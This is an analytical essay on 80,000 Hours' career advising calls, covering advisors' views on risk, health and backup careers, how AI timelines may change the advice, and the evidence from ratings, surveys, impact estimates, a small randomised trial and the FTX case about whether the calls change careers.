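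If a colleague is good at a task because they took an online statistics course in their spare time, anyone can copy that. But copying a colleague who works several hours a day longer might simply lead to burnout. Wiblin once pointed out to Hutchinson that she didn't worry about not being taller, although that might be useful too, and she found this reassuring. She still had difficulty with the comparison because traits such as calmness feel much more controllable than height, and therapy might change them a little. Often the only way to find out whether a trait can change is to try for a while, so the distinction between what people can and can't change is more useful for deciding when to stop after an honest attempt than for deciding whether to make one.

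She also reminds people how much good they can do in an ordinary job. She estimates that someone on the median British income who gives away 10% of it can typically save a life from malaria, so a backup career needn't leave anyone feeling useless. Wiblin wondered whether people could limit their worries about not achieving enough to one day a month.

By 2022, health had become a more prominent topic. Islam tells advisees who are struggling with their mental health to put that first, and thinks it helps to hear this from an outsider. Both advisors stressed that they aren't counsellors. Hutchinson said some advisees feel they are doing enough only if they give all their time and money to helping others, which is likely to burn them out. She might suggest that someone with a chronic illness spend a year looking for treatment, or just have an easy year, which she thought was "totally reasonable"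 over a 50-year career.

A person still needs money to live on during that year, and the advisors said little about where it would come from. Wiblin suggested that healthy members of a community could work harder while others recover, then swap places, but he was talking about effort rather than money.

### How much risk to take

When Wiblin and Hutchinson discussed other people's careers, Wiblin was inclined to tell people to move to another country or try something completely different. Hutchinson preferred safer, more standard routes and worried about people taking a year out to study on their own. Both thought this had a lot to do with imagining themselves in the other person's position. Wiblin had moved countries several times and had few ties, while Hutchinson owned a house and joked that she would prefer never to leave her small suburb.

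Wiblin mainly argued that people overlook their fallback positions. He had seen the same caution in people with no savings and in people with $200,000 in the bank, who could live for a couple of years without working. He wanted listeners to check how well they could cope if a plan failed, not to take "crazy career risks". Hutchinson agreed and added that parents often push their children towards slightly higher incomes. She had once prepared to move to San Francisco for 80,000 Hours and found the prospect much less bad than she had expected.

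Hutchinson didn't much mind the idea of starting again at the bottom of a new field, provided she could afford it. Wiblin was more cautious and had heard that employers can judge people for taking a step down. Both understood why, since someone reading a CV can't tell whether a gap was spent on useful study or followed a dismissal. Hutchinson suggested changing fields while still employed and with good references, and building a new network immediately.

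Hutchinson knows her caution can get in the way of good advice. When an undergraduate with a great job offer asked about dropping out, she found it impossible to recommend, because her own degree had mattered so much to her. Yet she had no strong argument against dropping out if the purpose of the degree was to get a good job, although some later jobs and visas require a degree.

Another advisee was choosing between British and American universities. Hutchinson prefers the American system, which lets students try several subjects before choosing one, but the advisee was worried about debt. She knew that her instinct would be strongly against borrowing without a clear way to repay it, but also that many graduates of top American universities pay off their loans, and this student planned to study computer science. So on the call she tried to give both sides. Afterwards she talked to a colleague.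 She also emailed a friend who had gone to a worse university than they could have, partly for a similar reason, and asked how they felt about it now. She then sent the advisee a summary of the different views.

This is a sensible way to deal with a bias she can't remove, because the advisee hears from people whose instincts differ from hers. But it can't correct a mistake they all share, such as a wrong assumption about what computer science graduates will earn. Wiblin went further in 2022, suggesting that many students should borrow more, for instance to replace a slow laptop or rent somewhere quiet enough to study. He called this advice slightly risky and said it shouldn't go to everyone. Islam pointed out that debt is psychologically difficult for some people, depending on their background, and suggested scholarships.

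The risks discussed so far fall on the person taking them. Risky career choices can also harm others, as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed. Hutchinson had praised its founder's high-risk choices in the follow-up, months before the collapse.

### Whether AI has changed the advice

The 2025 compilation still recommends applying to many places and writing to strangers. It also has a clip of the economist Michael Webb suggesting a very easy test, which is to ask a language model to play someone in a given job and describe their workday. This could help readers prepare questions, but it can't replace a conversation with someone who has done the job.

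80,000 Hours' newer advice pays more attention to timing. In an episode hosted by Zershaaneh Qureshi and recorded in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to decades with little further progress, and explained why not everyone needs to plan around the shortest. According to 80,000 Hours' announcement of the episode, a new graduate and a senior government official have very different amounts of influence, so people should weigh their career stage against how urgent the risks are. This complicates Hutchinson's argument for an easy year. One year is a fiftieth of a 50-year career, but about a third of the time left in the shortest scenario. Someone who is ill still needs to recover, but the length of their career is no longer as strong a reason to take the year.

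The advice about backup jobs may need more revision. In 2019 Hutchinson described consulting jobs as "very comfortably available" to students at top universities. *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-level Jobs* (2026), an article in Kellogg Insight from Northwestern University's business school, reports that AI is disrupting the entry-level job market in consulting and finance, and advises new graduates to look for companies that are going against the hiring trend. If these jobs are becoming scarce, students need a wider range of backups, and turning down an early consulting offer is riskier than it was when Hutchinson warned against accepting one too quickly.

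## Whether the calls change careers

Nobody can know how an advisee's career would have gone without the call. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours follow-up, Wiblin asked how anyone could know that the advice even pushes people in the right direction. Hutchinson said listeners should take the advice "with a lot of salt" and ask as many sensible people as they can. Her team has tried several ways to find out what the calls achieve, and the results are less favourable when the questions get closer to counterfactual impact.

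### Ratings

After a call, advisees get a feedback form to rate its usefulness from one to seven. In her interview, Hutchinson said about 65% of people gave a six or seven, which she thought was relatively good but could be better. Two years later, Islam put the figure at 70%. Neither said how many people returned the form. Some disappointed advisees had wanted very specific advice about one field, or had asked things like how much they needed to earn to be happy.

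The average rating has hardly moved since. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gives an average of 5.91 for 2020 and 6.03 for 2024, while calls rose from 284 to 1,317 a year. Advisees evidently didn't notice a drop in quality as the team grew, but better selection of advisees may have hidden a decline in the calls themselves. Applications rose even faster than calls, from 909 to 9,444, so the advisors could be choosier. They held about one call for every three applications in 2020 and one for every seven in 2024.

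The advisors also judge each call afterwards, and by the follow-up they thought about 80% had probably been worth having. They make this guess before the advisee has had time to act on the advice. Advisees' ratings have a similar limitation, since someone who is glad to hear that their plan makes sense may give the call a seven and carry on as before.

### Working through the user survey

80,000 Hours surveyed the users of all its services in 2020. Of the roughly 800 people it had advised, 175 replied. About half said advising had been important for taking a job or changing career, and 26% said it was the most important 80,000 Hours service for the change. Islam also sorted the replies by tone. Around half were positive about the call or had at least ticked the box saying it was important, and 37% didn't mention it. The remaining eighth were presumably neutral or critical.

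Islam warned that this doesn't mean half of all advisees benefited, because people whose careers had changed were more likely to fill in the survey. The result for advisees as a whole depends on the roughly 625 who didn't reply:

| Assumption about those who didn't reply | Advising important | Advising most important |
|---|---|---|
| None were affected | 11% | 6% |
| Affected a fifth as often as those who replied | 19% | 10% |
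| Affected as often as those who replied | 50% | 26% |

The figures in the first row are about 88 people (half of 175) and 46 people (26% of 175), each divided by 800. All three rows assume that there were exactly 800 advisees and that every answer was accurate. Even the lowest figures could be too high if some respondents credited advising with a change they would have made anyway, or too low because careers change slowly. During the same year's evaluation, the staff discovered a batch of plan changes from 2017 that they hadn't known about.

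At 2.25 hours of work per advisee, a rate of six per cent would mean that staff spent about 40 hours, or one working week, for each person who named advising as the most important service. That would be a good use of time if the new careers are much better than the old ones.

Wiblin wondered whether people tell 80,000 Hours what it wants to hear. Islam said the survey had asked about negative effects at several points, partly to counter this. Hutchinson added that Open Philanthropy had run its own survey about many organisations and passed on the answers of people who agreed to share them. Those people were less likely to be writing to please 80,000 Hours, but she expected people with nicer things to say to be more willing to share their answers.

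### Counterfactual impact and the DIPY estimate

People often tell the staff that there is a 90% chance they would be doing something else if it weren't for 80,000 Hours. After interviewing them in depth, the staff typically lower that estimate to about 30%. Wiblin suggested that people may find it hard to imagine how else they would have ended up doing something useful. Islam thought that many advisees were smart, altruistic people who would have come across effective altruism anyway.

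For the same reason, she thought it was relatively rare for advising to send someone in a completely different direction. More often it speeds up a move, and someone might start a really valuable job four or five years earlier than they otherwise would.

The difference greatly affects how much credit a call should get. Suppose someone moves into an important job and stays for 30 years (the figures are invented). If there was a 90% chance they would never have made the move without the call, the call gets credit for 27 years of work. At 30%, it gets credit for nine. If they would have made the same move four years later, it gets credit for four. In all three cases, the person could truthfully say in a survey that advising was important. The staff's 30% estimate is still their own judgement, made without a comparison group, so the correction is sensible but nobody knows whether it is large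 enough.

The staff combine judgements like these into an estimate in DIPYs. One DIPY is worth about a year of their own work, so an advisor has to produce at least one a year to break even. Islam's best estimate was between four and five a year, but she said it could be ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 0.4 to 50. Most of that range is above break-even, which is encouraging, but at the low end the calls were a poor use of time, producing less than half of what the advisor's time was worth.

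In the first part of the 80,000 Hours follow-up, Islam said she had done about 390 calls that year. At that pace, four to five DIPYs a year would mean one for every 80 to 100 calls. The estimate could be right even if most calls achieved nothing measurable, but it would then depend heavily on how the staff judged a few people. The team put little weight on the estimate. It concluded that advising was perhaps as valuable as the podcast and not quite as valuable as the website, which reaches far more people.

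Advising is also hard to expand. Hutchinson said that advisors need to understand people, know about many careers and be able to discuss values, and each can hold only so many calls. In 2019 she noticed that it was easier for her to get people to change jobs in global priorities research, where she had worked and knew the roles and the people. If that is typical, an average across all advisors and fields would not show large differences between them. 80,000 Hours considered hiring specialists but expected them to be hard to find, since they usually have good careers already. In its latest review, it still named staffing as the main limit on growth.

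### What a short conversation can change

Complete changes of direction are rare, which is roughly what one would expect from Agnes Callard's essay *Against Advice*. Callard says that coaching changes what a person values, while instructions only help people reach a goal they already have, such as getting to the library. As an example of advice that ends in platitudes, she cites an interview in which the novelist Margaret Atwood told new writers to write every day and admitted that she didn't do so herself.

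Wiblin's summary of the essay left out the part about values, which is more awkward for 80,000 Hours. An introduction to someone in biosecurity is close to an instruction in Callard's sense, and so is Islam's ladder of low-effort tests, which she thinks is useful even as generic advice. Getting somebody to care about a different problem is much closer to what Callard says a stranger can't do. The objection applies less to Hutchinson's conversations about climate change, because she was drawing out a concern for future people that her advisees already had.

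Encouragement doesn't fit neatly into Callard's scheme, because it can change what people do whether or not it changes what they value. Wiblin quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who used to run graduate admissions and offered PhD places to strong applicants for master's degrees. Cowen thought merely suggesting something more ambitious could greatly raise a young person's aspirations. Hutchinson agreed that such encouragement was a big part of what the calls contribute. One of her newest colleagues had been too nervous to apply for jobs that directly help with these problems until she told him on a call that he seemed like a great candidate.

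Callard also accepts that a person can learn from someone they have never met. She has remembered an image from one of Atwood's novels for almost thirty years. If she is right, a book recommended at the end of a call may sometimes do more to change a person's values than the call.

### When the advice went wrong

A survey can show that someone changed career because of a call without showing that the change was a good one. Before joining 80,000 Hours, Hutchinson gave the future charity founder mistaken advice, partly because she worried that the woman would lack mentors. In fact the woman had help from Joey Savoie and others, who had just set up a charity that texted mothers reminders to have their children vaccinated. Wiblin had been sceptical of the group's plans too. Hutchinson only found out that she was wrong because the woman ignored her. If the woman had taken the advice, nobody would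 have known what was lost, so mistakes of too much caution are probably undercounted.

Hutchinson also knew of people who had changed career and regretted it. Some found after three years that the new work didn't suit them, and went back feeling they had wasted the time. Others burned out at charities where the stakes felt extremely high, or in very competitive, highly paid jobs. Some of them later took work that they didn't think did much good but that let them look after themselves. She gave no numbers, and she named no one because such people may not want to be discussed on a podcast.

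Both advisors wanted people to get support and appreciation when a risk didn't work out. Islam said that a choice should be judged by whether it was right in expectation, not by how it turned out. That is fair to the person who took the risk, but an organisation that recommends similar risks to hundreds of people needs to count the failures to tell whether its expectations were right.

Hutchinson presented the most serious case as a success. When Wiblin asked about risky changes with uncertain outcomes, she named Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. He had been considering politics, then came across 80,000 Hours and decided on earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. He joined a trading firm and later left to start his own. Hutchinson said this now looked like "an excellent decision". Wiblin said that, to the extent 80,000 Hours had influenced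 Bankman-Fried, its impact had been "flying back and forth with the winds of fortune".

FTX collapsed in November 2022, with heavy losses for its customers, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In the month of the collapse, 80,000 Hours acknowledged in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it had encouraged him to earn to give and had celebrated his apparent success. It said it no longer endorsed him as a positive example, and added a note to the interview transcript. The following May, 80,000 Hours (2023) called featuring him "a mistake we now regret". The second edition of its career guide, published later that year, puts more emphasis on avoiding harm and uses him as a cautionary tale.

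Bankman-Fried's case shows how badly a running total of impact can mislead. Anyone adding up the good done by people 80,000 Hours had influenced would have got an excellent result in March 2022, largely because of him, and might have got a negative one by December. His case isn't direct evidence about the advising service, because Hutchinson didn't say that he had ever had a call.

### A randomised trial and later reviews

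A fairer test would be to offer calls to a random half of suitable applicants and compare the two halves later. 80,000 Hours considered this early on. In *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), its staff estimated that 107 plan changes took place from 2011 to 2013, but admitted that their way of collecting evidence could be biased. They hoped to hand the evaluation to outsiders and perhaps run a randomised trial.

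Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, ran a randomised trial of calls that lasted about an hour and were similar in style to 80,000 Hours' calls. It had 134 applicants, invited 68 of them at random and told the other 66 that it couldn't help. Sixty-two people had a call. Six months after they applied, it surveyed both groups about their attitudes, career plans and other signs of progress. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes the results as tentative evidence of positive effects, although attitudes didn't improve and the difference in career plans wasn't statistically significant. When the research group Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, it found effects of similar size, but none were significant.

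The main problem was that more people in the group without calls failed to answer the second survey. If those who did answer were unusual, the two groups being compared were no longer similar. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked what jobs people listed on LinkedIn, which didn't require a survey response. The LinkedIn results also looked promising, but they covered only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, and most career changes take longer. One commenter praised the study but would have been a bit more tentative about its results.

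The trial was also very small. Suppose 10% of applicants would change career within a few years anyway and a call raises this to 16% (these figures are also invented). A trial would need about 490 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. 80,000 Hours now gets enough applications in a year to run a trial of that size. But it would have to turn away people it wanted to advise, or draw lots only among borderline applicants, who may benefit less.

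80,000 Hours' latest review doesn't settle whether the calls change careers, because it reports applications, calls and ratings for advising but not how many people changed career. It does count results for two other services. It knows of 142 people who got a job or other opportunity in 2024 that they had found on its job board. Its sourcing team, which sends employers lists of candidates, had done 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 placements in which the searches had made some difference. For 15 of those placements, the team checked that the employer wasn't already considering the candidate and that the candidate hadn't applied by another route, which is a stricter test than asking people whether a call was important.

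Sourcing now concentrates on AI safety and governance, so those 24 placements are the closest thing in the review to a count of moves into AI safety. None of the evaluations includes a count of advisees who have made that move, though it is now the change 80,000 Hours most wants. The review also cites a 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, in which 34% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the biggest influences on their ability to do good. That figure covers the whole organisation, not just the calls, and leaves out people who tried its advice and then lost touch with the community. The staff acknowledged that keeping the review short had made it more positive.

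### Whose mistakes these are

The way advisors choose advisees can make a mistake look much more common than it is. If 300 of 1,000 applicants are too hesitant about applying for jobs, advisors might accept 40% of them, because encouragement would help, and 10% of the rest, many of whom already have good plans. They would then advise 120 hesitant people and 70 others, so they would see hesitation in 63% of calls, although only 30% of applicants have the problem. The share among people who never apply would still be unknown.

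Hutchinson's impression that underconfidence is common may therefore be accurate for her calls but wrong for a typical group of graduates. Vaidehi, an organiser who adapted the 2020 interview for other careers advisors, made a similar point in *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising*. Vaidehi described the typical advisee as fairly early in their career, possibly underconfident and suited to at least one of 80,000 Hours' priority causes, and asked other advisors to consider how similar their own advisees were.

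The success stories were also selected for how much the advisees had changed careers. When Wiblin remarked in the first part of the 80,000 Hours follow-up that the advisees seemed remarkably open to changing direction, Hutchinson replied with a laugh that he had asked for people who had changed their careers a lot.

80,000 Hours has also since changed how it selects people to advise. In a 2025 discussion, *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of the advising team said that applicants who aren't mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar. The team now also prefers people with several years of work experience. In 2019 Hutchinson said that she often couldn't help people well into a career much, because they had less freedom to move and it was usually clear what their background suited them for. Her lessons came mostly from people earlier in their careers, so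 they may not describe the mistakes of the people 80,000 Hours most wants to advise today.
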